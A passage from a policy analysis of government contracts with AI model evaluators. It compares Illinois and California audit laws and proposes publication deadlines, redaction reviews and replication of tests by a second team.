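| Who pays | The developer | Auditors pay to register; the summary doesn't specify who pays for an audit | Each side pays its own costs, unless the auditor finds a material breach |
| What must survive | The full report, which the developer keeps | The summary doesn't mention a duty to keep audit evidence | Gray Swan's records, for seven years |
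| Who may see the findings | The public and the state, with redactions | The audited company; the summary mentions no wider access | DSIT, which may pass them on |

The Illinois and California laws probably do not cover a government's own contract with an evaluator. The Illinois audits apply to developers. According to a California Assembly analysis, a 2025 draft of that state's law defined a covered audit as one that a state law requires. If the final law kept that definition, it would not cover voluntary tests or ordinary government purchases.

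### Publication with a deadline

DSIT may publish Gray Swan's findings whenever it considers this appropriate, so it can delay publication indefinitely. The earlier version of Illinois's bill offers a useful alternative. It would require a developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer would also have to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows.

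An evaluation contract could give DSIT 60 days for a security review. DSIT would then have to publish the findings, except for passages it marks as dangerous, commercially secret or needed for future tests. It would have to give a reason for withholding each passage and set a date to review it again. If the model was still unreleased, the 60 days could start on its release date, which would answer some of the developers' objections.

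The deadline should apply only to the report. If it also applied to transcripts and test items, an official who missed it could accidentally release a working attack, and nobody could undo that. The contract could guarantee some minimum information, such as the model version, the number of attempts, the number of excluded runs and whether the test machines could reach the internet.

Few people can judge whether a technical detail is dangerous, and they are usually busy running tests. An evaluator can save them time by writing a public version of its report from the start, as DSIT required RAND Europe to do. A greater danger is that DSIT could remove everything embarrassing and cite security as the reason. An auditor with security clearance could compare the public version with the full one and publish a short statement on whether the public version is fair.

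### A second team

DSIT could set aside part of each budget for repeating tests and, as in Gujarat, choose which ones at random after the first evaluator has delivered its results. On a £500,000 contract, repeating a fifth of the work would cost about £100,000 at the first team's rates, and probably more because the second team would need time to learn the test.

The second team should write its own grader, and use a different AI model if it needs one to score the answers. It also needs to run enough attempts to distinguish an error from chance. Suppose the first team reports that a model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, and the second team gets 20 of 100. Even if the model's true success rate was the same in both tests, a gap at least that large would occur about 10% of the time. With 400 attempts each, the same difference in rates would be very unlikely to result from chance.

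The two firms may be rivals, so the second could gain future work by criticising the first. DSIT can reduce this temptation by paying a flat fee whatever the result, and by having someone else read the transcripts if the teams disagree. Finding a second firm should be easier for cyber tests than for biological weapons tests, where AISI might have to use its own researchers. With each additional team, more people also know the questions.

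Because a second team needs the same model, DSIT would have to get the developer to promise to keep the tested version available for a fixed period, such as 90 days after the first report. This promise belongs in DSIT's agreement with the developer because the evaluator can't make it.
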